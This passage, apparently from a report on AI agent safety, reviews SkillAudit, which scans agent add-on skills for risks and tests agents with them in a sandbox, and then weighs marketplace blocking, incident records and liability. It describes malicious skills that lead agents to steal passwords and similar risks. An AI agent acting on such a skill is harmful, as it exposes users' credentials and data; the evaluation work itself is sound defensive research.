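SkillAudit, introduced in *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026), tests a skill before installation. A language model searches the skill's files for 21 kinds of risk. If it finds any, the system builds a test for each risk it found, runs an agent with the skill in a sandbox and records whether the agent does the risky thing. A prototype browser extension shows SkillAudit's report on the skill's page, where people decide whether to install the skill.

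The researchers ran SkillAudit on 226 highly ranked skills and rated 17 (7.5%) "Risky". That figure isn't comparable with Koi's 11.9%, because the 21 risks include careless programming as well as theft. On a separate set of 29 skills containing 186 planted problems, the scanner found 90.9% of them, but 50 of its 219 warnings were wrong.

The results also depended on the combination of agent and model. For the same findings, the sandbox tests confirmed 23% of the risks with one combination, 37% with another and 53% with a third. A single safety label on a skill's page can't show that difference. The researchers ran each test only once, and stronger models have come out since.

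The labels could mislead a lay user. A skill starts with 100 points and loses at most 15 for each serious risk, and only a score below 80 counts as "Risky". A skill whose only flaw was confirmed password theft would therefore score at least 85 and get the label "Caution". The 128 skills with a perfect score did not go through the sandbox safety tests, because the first scan had found nothing to test.

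SkillAudit also measures whether a skill is useful, and that measure may help lay users more than the safety score. With one of the newer models in the study, the agent met 76.3% of the task requirements without the skill and 94.6% with it. Where the agent already met more than 80% of the requirements without a skill, the average gain was only 3.4 percentage points. Users may often lose very little by declining an add-on, particularly with a strong model, so it makes sense to try the task without it first.

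The testing looks practical for a marketplace. Based on the study's averages, the six runs that measure usefulness take about 16 minutes of agent time and 250,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) per skill. The safety tests add to that, and the marketplace would have to repeat the tests after updates.

A marketplace then has to decide what to do with the result. Saha and Hemanth never block a skill in Skilldex, partly because they expect overly strict registries to lose users. Blocking every skill without a perfect SkillAudit score would have removed 98 of the 226. Blocking only the 17 risky ones and showing users the reasons for the other warnings seems a better compromise, though nobody has tested whether lay users understand those reasons.

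#### Incident histories

A public record of harm could replace some guesswork about an agent's risk. To be useful to a buyer, the record would have to include the product and version, the access the agent had, and an estimate of how many people used it. Without that estimate, the most popular agent would nearly always look the most dangerous.

Existing records are not built for this purpose. *Dutch Privacy Authority Warns of Rising AI Risks and Urges Immediate Regulation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary and concerns a regulator's general warnings, so it can't help anyone choose between two agents. A better record would need staff to check reports and companies willing to share embarrassing information, and it would still miss thefts that nobody noticed.

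#### Liability

If publishers had to pay for the harm their agents cause, they would have a stronger reason to prevent it, and victims might recover some of their losses. That would help the gym customer, who never agreed to any permissions. None of the studies described here measures whether liability makes agents safer, so the case for it rests on incentives.

Responsibility can be hard to assign. In the gym case, a court might consider the user who gave the instruction, the company behind the assistant, the developer of its language model and the business whose booking system allowed the change. The joint guidance warns that when several agents contribute to a decision, their records may not show which one caused an error.

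Liability would work best against established companies with money and a reputation to lose. It would do little to deter someone who publishes a malicious skill from an anonymous account and abandons the account a week later. Making the marketplace liable would give victims someone to seek compensation from, but the marketplace would probably respond by checking publishers' identities and refusing many free add-ons from volunteers.
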